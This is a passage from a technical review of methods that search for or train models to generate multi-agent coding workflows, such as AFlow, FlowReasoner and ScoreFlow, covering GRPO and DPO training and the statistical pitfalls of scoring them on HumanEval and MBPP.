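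With the same worker, AFlow's HumanEval score ranges from 90.9% to 94.7% across papers, a spread larger than the lead SEW or A²Flow claims over it. Even the score for a single call differs by seven points between two of the papers, which must come from the prompt, the model version or the way the program extracts the code. ADAS, an older method, scored 53.4% on MBPP when Zhang and colleagues ran it and 73.0% when Liu and colleagues did, again with GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the worker, Liu and colleagues found ADAS slightly ahead of AFlow on MBPP, 71.0% to 70.0%. On this evidence, a search with these methods usually beats a single call to a small model, but it isn't clear which method is best. Scores are comparable only within one paper, and even those comparisons call for caution because each paper ranks its own method first.

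Liu and colleagues could not report a score for AFlow on LiveCodeBench because the runs got stuck executing generated scripts that never finished. A search needs to kill any execution that exceeds a time limit, or one infinite loop can hold up a whole round.

### Back to one workflow per problem

Two other systems use similar methods but don't settle on one workflow. MaAS, from 2025, starts with a fixed network of ready-made operators and trains on example problems to learn which operators to use for a given problem, so harder problems can take longer paths through the network. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on their six benchmarks outside coding, its average was below AFlow's with both worker models (72.6% against 76.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They left it out of their MBPP comparison because they had trouble reproducing its results.

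*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also drops the training phase and runs a new search for each problem, on two levels. The upper level splits the problem into subtasks and draws a graph of their dependencies. A language model proposes several graphs, and the search keeps the one that scores best for coverage, consistency and simplicity. The lower level then looks for a small program for each subtask, starting from a single direct call and expanding it with a search like AFlow's that uses the same selection formula. If a subtask keeps failing, the upper level redraws the graph around it and keeps the subtasks that have already succeeded. A gate selects which subtasks to search, since these searches account for most of the cost.

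Li and colleagues analyze the total work of drawing the graphs, running the searches that the gate lets through, and making repairs. By their analysis, splitting a task helps when its subtasks barely depend on each other, and the advantage shrinks as dependencies and repairs increase. They report that HierFlow beats competitive baselines on question answering, mathematics and code. Answers to exercises like HumanEval's are often only a few lines, which leaves little to split, so most of the benefit probably comes on longer tasks.

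HierFlow has no validation set, so it first runs each candidate, a small program, on made-up inputs to see whether it executes. A language model then grades the program for completeness and consistency. This grade is the model's opinion, whereas AFlow's score is a count of solved problems.

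## Training a model to write the workflow

A search like AFlow's leaves the meta-agent unchanged, so each new benchmark needs a new search. Several systems instead train the model that writes the workflows, and they do it in much the same order. They collect example workflows from a strong model, fine-tune a small open model to imitate them, and then let the small model write its own workflows and reinforce the ones that work.

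### Imitating a stronger model

*FlowReasoner* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the main example for coding. It trained a small meta-agent because untrained open models often wrote faulty workflows in tests on BigCodeBench. Commercial models did better, which Gao and colleagues attributed to better instruction-following. The strongest models can now do without the training. *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 as an untrained meta-agent and solved 39 of 40 HumanEval and MBPP problems after several rounds of feedback. Training now seems useful mainly as a way to get a cheap meta-agent.

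To make the training data, Gao and colleagues had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, write workflows for coding problems over several rounds. In each round R1 reasoned about the problem, wrote a workflow and received the result of running it. They joined the rounds into one long text with the final workflow at the end, so the small model also sees failed attempts and the reasoning that repaired them. This gave about 1,400 examples. Fine-tuning then minimises the average of

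−log P(R, S | I, q)

where q is the problem, I the instruction, R the joined reasoning, S the final workflow, and P the probability that the small model gives to that text. Gao and colleagues did this with 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, for at most three passes through the data. The examples came from three datasets, presumably the three test benchmarks, and the paper has no account of how the researchers kept training and test problems apart.

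Imitation is limited because the loss falls as the small model's text gets closer to R1's, even when a better workflow exists.

### How GRPO works

Gao and colleagues next train the small model with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own workflows, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network about as large as the model to predict how well an answer will do, and training compares the actual result with that prediction. GRPO replaces that network with the average score of several answers the model gives to the same problem.

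For one problem, the steps are:

1. The current model writes G outputs.
2. A grader gives output i a reward r_i.
3. Each output gets an *advantage*, A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), which is positive if it beat the group's average.
4. The training changes the weights θ to increase

J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in output i, and ρ is the probability of token t under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

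Suppose a model writes five workflows for a problem and two of them solve it. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each success gets an advantage of +1.22 and each failure gets −0.82. Increasing J makes the tokens of the successful workflows more likely. With ε at 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability ends once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, which limits how much one lucky group can change the model.

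If all five workflows score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. On an easy benchmark, this will happen with most groups. The group also has to be large enough to give a reliable average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people often run GRPO with many samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and Gao and colleagues used five. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the average of 64 samples has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the average of five has one of about 22. The small group is understandable because every sample requires running workflows that call the worker several times, but it makes training noisy.

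*FlowReasoner* prints the GRPO objective with the advantage outside the minimum, as min(ρ, clip(ρ)) · A. This makes no difference for a successful output, but for a failed one the clip no longer limits how far an update can lower its probability. Gao and colleagues describe their method as standard GRPO, so this is probably a typesetting error, and the objective in *DeepSeekMath* is the better one to use when reimplementing FlowReasoner.

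### FlowReasoner's reward and its ten rounds

A FlowReasoner output is a run of several rounds, each with its own reasoning, workflow and execution result. Each round's score combines the solution's pass rate, the complexity of the workflow's abstract syntax tree (the structure a parser builds from code), and diversity, measured as a ratio of distinct content. Gao and colleagues don't give the weights or say whether a bigger tree raises or lowers the score, though efficiency is one of their stated aims. These details matter when nearly every run passes, because the runs then differ mostly in complexity and diversity, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those differences.

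The score r_j of round j then becomes

r̃_j = k^j · (r_j − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R holds the scores of all rounds in all runs for the problem. A run's advantage is the sum of r̃_j over the rounds after round T. With k = 1.1 and T = 3, the first three rounds count for nothing, and if a run has ten rounds, the last one weighs 1.77 times as much as the fourth. A run that starts badly and uses the feedback well can still come out ahead.

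*DeepSeekMath* had tried a similar scheme, in which each token gets credit only for the reasoning steps that end after it. Gao and colleagues also describe summing the subsequent rewards, but their formula has a fixed cut-off, so every token in a run gets the same credit.

FlowReasoner also works in rounds when it solves test problems. It writes a workflow, runs it three times, gets the pass rate and tries again, for ten rounds and up to thirty executions per problem. Gao and colleagues define the pass rate by comparison with the ground truth, and the final workflow is the one with the highest pass rate. The meta-agent therefore receives graded results on a problem while it is still solving it. The next section covers how this affects the scores.

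### What the training achieved

The table gives the pass@1 percentages that Gao and colleagues report. LLM-Blender is a hand-designed method that ranks several answers and fuses the best ones.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, one call | 95.42 | 74.19 | 57.67 | 71.37 |
| LLM-Blender with o1-mini | 96.37 | 78.65 | 59.51 | 74.22 |
| AFlow | 94.15 | 82.40 | 59.83 | 75.63 |
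| MaAS | 95.42 | 84.16 | 60.33 | 76.81 |
| FlowReasoner-14B with o1-mini | 97.26 | 92.15 | 63.53 | 81.89 |
| FlowReasoner-14B with GPT-4o-mini | 94.52 | 82.27 | 59.75 | – |

FlowReasoner's main result is a gain of 10.52 points over a single o1-mini call, most of it from MBPP. Its lead over the other automatic methods is harder to judge, because Gao and colleagues took those methods' settings from the MaAS paper and don't name the worker. AFlow's scores here are within about a point of those its inventors got with GPT-4o-mini. If that was the worker, the fair comparison is with the last row, where FlowReasoner ties with AFlow and comes slightly behind MaAS on all three benchmarks, despite its ten rounds of feedback. Much of FlowReasoner's lead would then come from o1-mini.

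Reinforcement learning added little to imitation, raising the 7B model's overall score from 78.89% to 80.53% and the 14B model's from 81.50% to 81.89%. On HumanEval the 14B model gained 0.08 points, a fraction of one problem. Doubling the size of the meta-agent helped more. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned 14B model was already 2.6 points ahead of the 7B one. Most of FlowReasoner's advantage over a single call must therefore come from imitating R1, from the ten rounds of feedback, or from the operators. Gao and colleagues report no run of the trained model with fewer rounds, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

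The trained model's workflows also run with worker models that weren't used in training. With GPT-4o-mini, they beat a single call by 3.4 points on BigCodeBench, 6.0 on HumanEval and 10.5 on MBPP. On the same benchmarks, in the same order, they scored 61.12%, 96.52% and 89.82% with Claude 3.5, and 52.67%, 93.69% and 78.90% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Gao and colleagues conclude that the trained model isn't tied to a particular worker. But they don't report single-call scores for Claude and Qwen, so we can't tell how much the workflows help with those two.

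### ScoreFlow: learning from better and worse pairs

*ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler training method than GRPO. Its meta-agent is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its worker is GPT-4o-mini. For each training problem, the meta-agent writes eight workflows, the worker runs them, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. Any two workflows for the same problem with different scores form a pair of winner and loser. The meta-agent is trained on these pairs and then writes new workflows, for three iterations. It writes a separate workflow for every problem, although Gao and colleagues class ScoreFlow as a task-level method. Unlike FlowReasoner, it doesn't go through rounds of feedback on test problems.

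The starting point is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(r_w − r_l), with r = β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and r measures how much more likely training has made workflow y than it was under the reference model. The loss falls as r rises for the winner relative to the loser. Plain DPO treats every pair alike, even though some winners are ahead mostly by luck. If a coding workflow runs three times, its solve rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A result of 1 against 0 is good evidence that the winner is better, but 2/3 against 1/3 could easily reverse in the next three runs.

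Wang, Yang and colleagues' version, Score-DPO, draws pairs with probability proportional to (s_w − s_l)³, where s is the score, so it draws the clear pair 27 times as often as the doubtful one. It also multiplies r_w by s_w and r_l by 1 − s_l, which leaves the clear pair's terms unchanged and reduces the doubtful pair's to two thirds of their value.

| Fine-tuning method, same pipeline | HumanEval | MBPP |
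|---|---|---|
| None (a single call to the worker) | 90.1 | 69.5 |
| Imitating the winners | 93.4 | 82.0 |
| PPO | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| DPO | 95.9 | 82.9 |
| Score-DPO | 95.9 | 84.7 |

On code, the refinements add fairly little. Imitating the winning workflows accounts for 12.5 of the 15.2 points gained on MBPP, and plain DPO matches Score-DPO on HumanEval. Score-DPO does better on competition mathematics, with 64.4% against 60.4% for DPO. The comparison doesn't include an untrained Llama meta-agent, so part of the gain on MBPP may come from the operators the meta-agent could call, which include one for running tests, rather than from training.

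In the same experiments, AFlow scored 92.9% on HumanEval and 82.9% on MBPP, but with GPT-4o-mini as its meta-agent, whereas the AFlow paper used the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ScoreFlow's advertised improvement of 8.2% matches its lead over the average of all eight baselines. Its lead over AFlow, the best baseline, was smaller, with average scores of 85.3% and 80.6% across six benchmarks.

ScoreFlow's workflows transferred well on HumanEval when GPT-4o replaced the worker model at test time. They scored 97.7%, compared with 94.7% for AFlow's workflows and 93.1% for a single call. Using Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama as the meta-agent lowered the score by about half a point.

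### MetaFlow: one workflow for a benchmark, without a search

FlowReasoner and ScoreFlow write a workflow for each problem. *From Search to Synthesis* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, MetaFlow, to write one workflow for a whole benchmark. Its input describes the task and the available operators but does not include the individual problems. A user could then add an operator by describing it in ordinary language, without new training or a new search.

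Luo and colleagues also started with imitation, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 1,300 workflows that a larger model, Qwen-Max, had written for GSM8K, DROP (a reading-comprehension benchmark), MBPP and HumanEval. They then used GRPO, which compares several workflows for the same benchmark. A workflow's reward is the share of sampled problems it solves, and all workflows in a group are scored on the same sample, a technique called common random numbers. Training rotates among four operator sets so that the model doesn't memorise one. The average reward rose from 0.67 to about 0.88 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. This is a bigger improvement than Gao and colleagues saw, though it is a gain in training reward rather than test score.

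MetaFlow scored 77.5% on MBPP, compared with 69.5% for a single LLM call, 82.9% for AFlow and 84.7% for ScoreFlow. Luo and colleagues copied the other three figures from the ScoreFlow paper instead of rerunning the methods. They trained MetaFlow on MBPP, so its score there doesn't show how well it adapts to tasks it wasn't trained on. They also trained it on HumanEval and list that among their test sets, but their results table leaves it out.

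The MetaFlow paper describes its method as needing a single inference, but its reported results took more than that. For each benchmark, MetaFlow generated 20 workflows, ran each on 50 validation problems and kept the best, for a total of 1,000 workflow runs. AFlow's search on HumanEval, with 20 rounds, five runs each and 33 validation problems, needs at most 3,300. MetaFlow is cheaper, and it doesn't require paying a commercial model to write the candidates, but it reduces the number of workflow runs only by a factor of about three. With an operator it had never seen, a vector search for question answering, MetaFlow needed 76 attempts before one beat a plain retrieval baseline. The best of 100 attempts scored 0.74, against 0.46 for the baseline.

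### FlowSteer: building the workflow edit by edit

All the models described so far write a complete program at once, and one wrong operator name can ruin it. In *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the meta-agent builds the workflow as a graph, one edit per turn. An edit can add, delete or change an operator, write its prompt, or insert a parallel branch, a condition or a loop. After each edit, a checker reports whether it worked and, if not, why it failed and how to repair it. When the meta-agent issues the finish command, the worker runs the graph on the problem.

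The training uses GRPO with a mask that limits the updates to the tokens the meta-agent wrote, excluding the checker's messages in between. The reward for a right answer counts only if the graph meets a separate structural standard, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues use to prevent shortcuts such as stopping early with an oversimplified graph. This may be the wrong incentive for short Python functions, since a very simple graph is sometimes enough.

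With GPT-4o-mini as the worker, FlowSteer scored 84.38% on MBPP and 92.96% on HumanEval, and AFlow scored 83.20% and 90.62%. Each test set had 128 problems, so FlowSteer's lead is one or two problems on MBPP and three on HumanEval. A single call scored 64.84% and 82.81%.

In FlowSteer's ablations, its MBPP score fell to 64.06% without reinforcement learning, no better than a single call, and to 57.81% when the meta-agent could not edit over several turns. In FlowReasoner, reinforcement learning added only a quarter of a point on MBPP to the 14B model, probably because the model had already been trained to imitate R1. The FlowSteer paper describes no imitation stage. A small model needs some training before it can write useful workflows, and either imitation or reinforcement learning may provide most of what it needs.

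FlowSteer also has the most recent evidence on transfer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the meta-agent with GPT-OSS-120B as the worker, then froze the meta-agent and paired it with other workers. The average score over twelve benchmarks, including question answering and mathematics, rose from 58.25% to 72.37% with GPT-4o-mini and by less, from 78.37% to 87.23%, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

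### MetaAgent-X: training the worker too

None of the systems above trains the worker. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains it together with the meta-agent, which the paper calls the designer. A single Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters fills both roles, using a different prompt for each. The model is first trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2 on 3,000 examples of design and 8,000 of execution.

When a workflow fails, it is hard to tell whether the design was poor or the worker wrote bad code inside a good design. In *MetaAgent-X*, the designer writes four workflows for each problem and the worker runs each of them four times. The method scores each design by its average result over its four runs, compared with the other three designs, and scores each run by its own result, compared with all sixteen runs. Suppose one design succeeds in three runs out of four and the others succeed in one out of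 four. The good design gets an advantage of +1.73 despite its one failed run, and the worker's steps in that run get −0.77.

Updating the worker and the designer at once worked at first, but then training collapsed and the model repeated meaningless tokens. Training therefore alternates between 30 steps for the worker and 30 for the designer. The table gives the 8B model's average pass rate over three sets of contest-style problems (LiveCodeBench, APPS and CodeContests). The single-agent and imitation-only averages were calculated from the separate scores in *MetaAgent-X*.

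| What the training updates | Average on code |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one agent, no workflow) | 22.9 |
| One agent with GRPO, no workflow | 24.9 |
| Both parts, imitation only | 27.0 |
| Then the designer only | 27.5 |
| Then the worker only | 30.7 |
| Then both, alternating | 32.0 |

Reinforcement learning on the designer alone improved on imitation by half a point, much as in FlowReasoner, while reinforcement learning on the worker alone added 3.7 points. This suggests training the worker first when its weights are available. The full system's gains over the untrained agent varied by benchmark, from 22.8% to 41.0% on LiveCodeBench but only from 15.75% to 17.0% on CodeContests. With the 4B model, a single agent trained with GRPO beat the full system on CodeContests, by 18.6% to 14.2%.

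The trained designer often chose very simple workflows. On APPS, it assigned 55% of the problems to a single agent, 44% to a pair in which one agent reviews the other's solution, and 1% to an ensemble. On the harder CodeContests problems, it assigned 27% to a single agent and 62% to a pair with a reviewer.

### What a bad workflow costs

Luo and colleagues offer one reason why MetaFlow trails ScoreFlow. When a model writes one workflow for a whole benchmark, a single syntax error results in a score of zero on every problem, whereas the same error affects only one problem when the model writes a separate workflow for each.

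The argument holds for an untested workflow, but testing changes it. If three in ten generated workflows crash, which is close to the rate Luo and colleagues saw with their unfamiliar operator, a query-level method without any check loses about 30% of its problems. A task-level method that generates 20 candidates and runs them on validation problems fails completely only if all 20 crash, a chance of 0.3²⁰, or about three in a hundred billion. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 20, so crashes can't explain much of the seven-point gap on MBPP. MetaFlow's workflow more likely ran without crashing but solved fewer problems.

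A query-level method has to catch crashes separately for each problem. FlowReasoner uses its ten rounds to do this. Cheng and colleagues' system rejects any program that doesn't parse, has no entry point or never calls an agent, and sends the errors back to the meta-agent for another try. A builder could also make the system fall back on a single call to the worker, so that a crash would lose at most the workflow's advantage over that call. A workflow that runs but turns a right answer into a wrong one is harder to catch, because a single problem has no validation set to show the pattern.

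### Does every problem need its own workflow?

*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares ScoreFlow, which writes a new workflow for every problem, with three ways of using workflows found by AFlow. AFlow used Qwen3-8B as the meta-agent and Qwen-Plus as the worker. The first test measured AFlow's best workflow. The second ran that workflow five times and counted a problem as covered if any run solved it. The third ran AFlow's top five workflows once each and counted coverage the same way.

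| Setting | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow's best workflow, average score | 99.24 | 96.58 | 82.92 | 90.30 |
| The same workflow, solved in any of five runs | 99.24 | 96.87 | 83.39 | 92.45 |
| AFlow's top five, solved by any of them | 100.00 | 97.35 | 87.04 | 93.87 |
| ScoreFlow, average score | 98.91 | 97.79 | 84.35 | 91.48 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a small set of shared workflows can cover at least as many problems as query-level generation. But the two middle rows report pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, while the ScoreFlow row reports pass@1. To match that coverage when submitting one answer, a system would need to recognise the right answer among the five. For code, visible tests can partly do this. The middle rows also don't fully support the claim that repeated runs explain most of ScoreFlow's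 gain, since on GSM8K and MATH even five attempts with perfect selection solved fewer problems than ScoreFlow did on average.

Comparing AFlow's best workflow directly with ScoreFlow is fairer, and on code the two tie. AFlow's workflow scored 99.24% on HumanEval, missing only one of the 131 test problems, so no method could do noticeably better. On MBPP, AFlow scored 89.74% and ScoreFlow 89.63%. They also used similar numbers of tokens. Counting search, training data and writing workflows, but not running them on the test problems, ScoreFlow used 3.9 million tokens on each benchmark, while AFlow used 5.3 million on HumanEval and 3.9 million on MBPP. But AFlow searches only once, while ScoreFlow uses more tokens to write a workflow for each new problem.

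The study also casts doubt on the value of the most token-intensive part of AFlow's search. Wang, Xu and colleagues took the five workflows with the highest validation scores and ranked them on every test problem, with ties sharing the better rank. The average ranks stayed close to 1 on all four benchmarks in the table, so the five were tied for first on most problems. The search therefore uses millions of tokens to choose among workflows that mostly perform equally well.

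The paper's own method, SCALE, uses fewer tokens. After a few ordinary AFlow rounds, it asks the meta-agent to predict a new workflow's accuracy from its code and runs the workflow on only 1–3% of the validation problems. If the prediction and the measured score differ by more than a set tolerance, SCALE moves its estimate towards the measured score. It scored 98.47% on HumanEval with 79% fewer tokens than AFlow, and 90.32% on MBPP with 83% fewer.

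But the predictions alone had a correlation of only 0.05 with the scores from full validation, compared with 0.68 for the small sample of real runs and 0.52 for the two combined. HumanEval has only 33 validation problems, so 3% of them is a single problem. On MBPP, using only the predictions (90.62%) or only the small sample (91.20%) scored slightly higher than using both. The simplest explanation is that, with this worker, almost any reasonable workflow does about equally well on MBPP.

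Cheng and colleagues defend query-level workflows with a different test, a mixture of 40 coding, 40 mathematics and 40 question-answering problems. AFlow's single workflow solved 90% of the coding problems and none of the others, while their system scored 89.6% overall. The difference is real but fairly easy to avoid, because a step that recognises the type of question could send it to one of three shared workflows. Cheng and colleagues mention this option but object to maintaining a separate system for each domain. On the coding problems alone, their system solved three more of the 40 than AFlow did. They report the better of two configurations of their system, which slightly inflates its results.

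The case for generating a new workflow for each problem is therefore weak for a tool that only writes short Python functions. It should be stronger where coding problems differ more from each other, as in BigCodeBench, but Wang, Xu and colleagues didn't test that benchmark. The closest evidence is in Gao and colleagues' results, where FlowReasoner wrote a separate workflow for each problem and solved 59.75% of BigCodeBench with GPT-4o-mini as the worker. AFlow used a single shared workflow, probably with the same worker, and solved 59.83%.

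## Scoring a candidate workflow: visible tests, noise and selection

Every search and training run described so far depends on a score. To get one, a script runs the workflow m times on each of n problems and grades each submitted solution with the hidden tests. Let y_ij be 1 if the workflow solves problem i on run j, and 0 if it gives a wrong answer, crashes or runs out of time. The score is

S = (1/nm) Σ_i Σ_j y_ij

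With m = 1, this is plain pass@1. The score can be too high because the workflow had access to the tests that grade it, because of chance, or because it was selected for having the highest score among many. A paper can guard against one of these problems and still have the others.

A clean experiment keeps three sets of tests apart.

| Tests | Who may use them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | The workflow, while it solves a problem | Finding and repairing bugs |
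| Hidden tests of the validation problems | The search or the training | Comparing candidate workflows |
| Hidden tests of the test problems | Nobody until the end | The published score |

### Which tests the workflow can use

AFlow's Test operator (Zhang et al.) runs the public examples on HumanEval and the first of each problem's three tests on MBPP. If the MBPP grader then runs all three, the workflow has already used one of the grading tests.

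The comparison with a single call is the weaker point. On HumanEval, a single call can read the docstring examples even though it can't run them. On MBPP, the workflow gets an `assert` that may clear up an ambiguous task, so the comparison is fair only if the single call's prompt contains the same `assert`. To check this, a builder can add a control that makes a single call with the visible test in its prompt. Any gain from the bare prompt to this control comes from the information in the test, and only the workflow's further gain over the control is due to the workflow itself.

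The call functions printed in FlowReasoner (Gao et al.) take a list called `test_cases`. One of the printed workflows runs the list with the Test operator, four paste it into the worker's prompt, and two ignore it. The paper does not specify whether these are the tests that grade the final answer. Anyone who reuses the code can check by comparing what the evaluation script passes as `test_cases` with what the grader runs.

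If the visible tests are the same as the tests used for scoring, the workflow's score measures how well the worker writes code to pass a full set of given tests. This is reasonable to measure, since programmers often write tests first, but a fair comparison would require giving the single-call baseline the same tests and a similar number of attempts.

If the lists differ, the steps inside each workflow are clean, but the choice of workflow is not, because FlowReasoner keeps whichever of its ten workflows scores best against the ground truth for that same problem. The choice would be clean only if "ground truth" meant visible tests, which would be an odd use of the term.

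Using the grading tests to choose among a workflow's attempts can raise its score a lot without improving any solution. Suppose a workflow always solves 60 out of 100 problems, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time. One attempt at each problem scores 70% on average. Picking the best of ten attempts at each problem with those tests raises the score to about 80%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They had three models attempt each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times and submitted one attempt per task. When the model picked the attempt it judged best, the average score was 72.3%, compared with 68.2% for a single attempt. When they used the grading tests to pick, the score was 82.0%, compared with 67.6% for a single attempt. Selecting with the grading tests therefore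 added about ten points more than selecting by the model's own judgement. These tasks are longer than anything in HumanEval or MBPP, so the effect probably differs in size on those benchmarks, but the mechanism is the same.

### Where FlowReasoner's ten points come from

FlowReasoner's 10.52-point gain over a single o1-mini call comes from the "Overall" column, which isn't the plain average of the three benchmarks. An average weighted by 300 BigCodeBench, 131 HumanEval and 341 MBPP problems matches all thirteen rows of the main results table to within about 0.01 points. The HumanEval and MBPP counts match the usual test split, which is four fifths of HumanEval's 164 problems and of the 426 MBPP problems that Austin and colleagues edited by hand. The 300 would be a sample of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks.

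The table below breaks down the gain using these weights. Its last column divides the gain by o1-mini's failure rate to give the net share of o1-mini's failures that the workflows repaired.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Gain in points | Contribution to overall gain | Net share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 341 | 17.96 | 7.93 | 70% |
| BigCodeBench | 300 | 5.86 | 2.28 | 14% |
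| HumanEval | 131 | 1.84 | 0.31 | 40% |

MBPP supplies three quarters of the headline gain. If the three benchmarks counted equally, the gain would be 8.55 points.

The workflows repaired 70% of o1-mini's failures on MBPP but only 14% on BigCodeBench (last column). The HumanEval figure rests on two or three problems. The gap between MBPP and BigCodeBench would probably be smaller if the workflows mainly improved the worker's reasoning. It fits better with the idea that many MBPP failures come from vague task descriptions, which the tests clarify. So most of the gain comes from the benchmark where access to tests is likely to matter most, and it is unclear how much of that access was legitimate.

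The 18-point gain on 341 MBPP problems is more than six standard errors, so it is too large to be luck. Many of the smaller gains that papers on generated workflows report could be due to chance.

### How noisy a score is

If a workflow solves each of n problems with probability p, independently, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this error for the test sets in use, with a typical score for each.

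| Problem set | Size | One problem is worth | Typical score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, validation | 33 | 3.0 points | 90% | 5.2 points |
| HumanEval, test | 131 | 0.76 points | 95% | 1.9 points |
| MBPP, test | 341 | 0.29 points | 85% | 1.9 points |
| BigCodeBench sample | 300 | 0.33 points | 60% | 2.8 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured score, so a workflow that scores 95% on the HumanEval test problems could have a true rate anywhere from about 91% to 99%. Most of the differences between methods in the earlier sections are smaller than that range.

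The standard error combines two kinds of luck. One is which problems happen to be in the set, and the other is how the workflow does on a particular run. If p_i is the chance that the workflow solves problem i, the variance of the score is

V/n + U/(nm)

where V is the variance of p_i across problems and U is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). Only the second term shrinks with more runs. Suppose a workflow always solves 90% of the problems of some kind and solves the rest half the time. On 131 problems, one run has a standard error of 1.9 points, three runs have 1.5, and no number of runs gets below 1.3. Someone who cares only about those 131 problems can drop the first term, and three runs then give 0.8. But a builder usually wants to know how the workflow will do on problems outside the benchmark.

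Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same benchmark. They tested three open models in two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools) at two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real issue from a GitHub repository, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and a paper based on a single run could have reported any of the ten.

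Setting the temperature to 0 didn't eliminate the variation between runs. In theory the model then always picks its most likely next token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change the choice. In one example, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 matched for the first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for" a class and the other "Let me check" the source code. The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also reduce accuracy. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold.

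A workflow for short functions takes far fewer steps than these agents, so small differences have fewer chances to grow, but its benchmarks are also smaller. With the same mix of problems, the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become 2.9 points on 131. The real figure is probably lower, because HumanEval's problems are easier and most workflows solve them every time. Measuring it requires running the workflow several times.

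Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. With σ as the standard deviation between runs and δ as the difference to detect, the usual formula for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

runs per system ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

When σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Zhang and colleagues use three test runs, which is better than the single run in many papers but too few to detect a difference of one or two points at this level of noise.

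They also recommend reporting pass@k and the stricter pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed, alongside pass@1. For DeepSWE-preview in the second scaffold, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Workflows with the same pass@1 can differ a lot on pass^k, which may matter more to someone who plans to run a workflow unattended.

### The best of twenty equal workflows

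Selection makes noise worse. Suppose that AFlow's twenty rounds produce twenty workflows which all have a true success rate of 90%, and that the search scores each one once on the 33 HumanEval validation problems. Assume for now that every outcome is independent, both across problems and across workflows. The chance that a given workflow solves all 33 is 0.9³³, or 3.1%. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is 47%. If F(k) is the probability that a single workflow solves at most k problems, the expected score of the best one is

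(1/33) Σ_{k=0}^{32} (1 − F(k)²⁰)

which comes to 98.2%. The search reports a workflow that seems to have improved by eight points, and no workflow is any better than the others.

The independence assumption is too pessimistic, because all candidates face the same 33 problems. An unusually easy set raises all twenty scores, so it favors no candidate. Problems that every workflow solves, or that none does, don't affect the ranking either. Suppose instead that all twenty workflows always solve 27 of the problems and solve each of the other six 45% of the time. The true rate is again 90%.

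| Assumption | Expected best score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All outcomes independent, one run | 98.2% |
| 27 problems always solved, six solved 45% of the time, one run | 96.7% |
| The same, average of five runs | about 93% |

AFlow scores every candidate five times, but the last row applies to it only if a workflow's results on the six doubtful problems vary from run to run. At a low temperature, a candidate may solve the same doubtful problems every time, for example because a phrase in one of its prompts happens to suit them. Five runs then give nearly the same result, and the best score stays close to 97%. Repeated runs reduce the noise between runs, but the search can still select a workflow that happens to fit these 33 problems unusually well.

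Real searches can produce nearly equal candidates. In a study described in the previous section, AFlow's five best workflows tied on most test problems. A search over such candidates ranks them mostly by noise.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, since whoever wins a noisy contest was probably lucky as well as good. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with correcting for it in adaptive benchmarking, where earlier scores determine what gets tried next. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give a simple bound. They study a loop much like AFlow's, in which a language model repeatedly edits the *harness* of an agent, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a model whose weights don't change. If the search keeps the best of K candidates, and the noise in each score has scale s, the winner's score exceeds its true value by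 at most

s · √(2 ln K)

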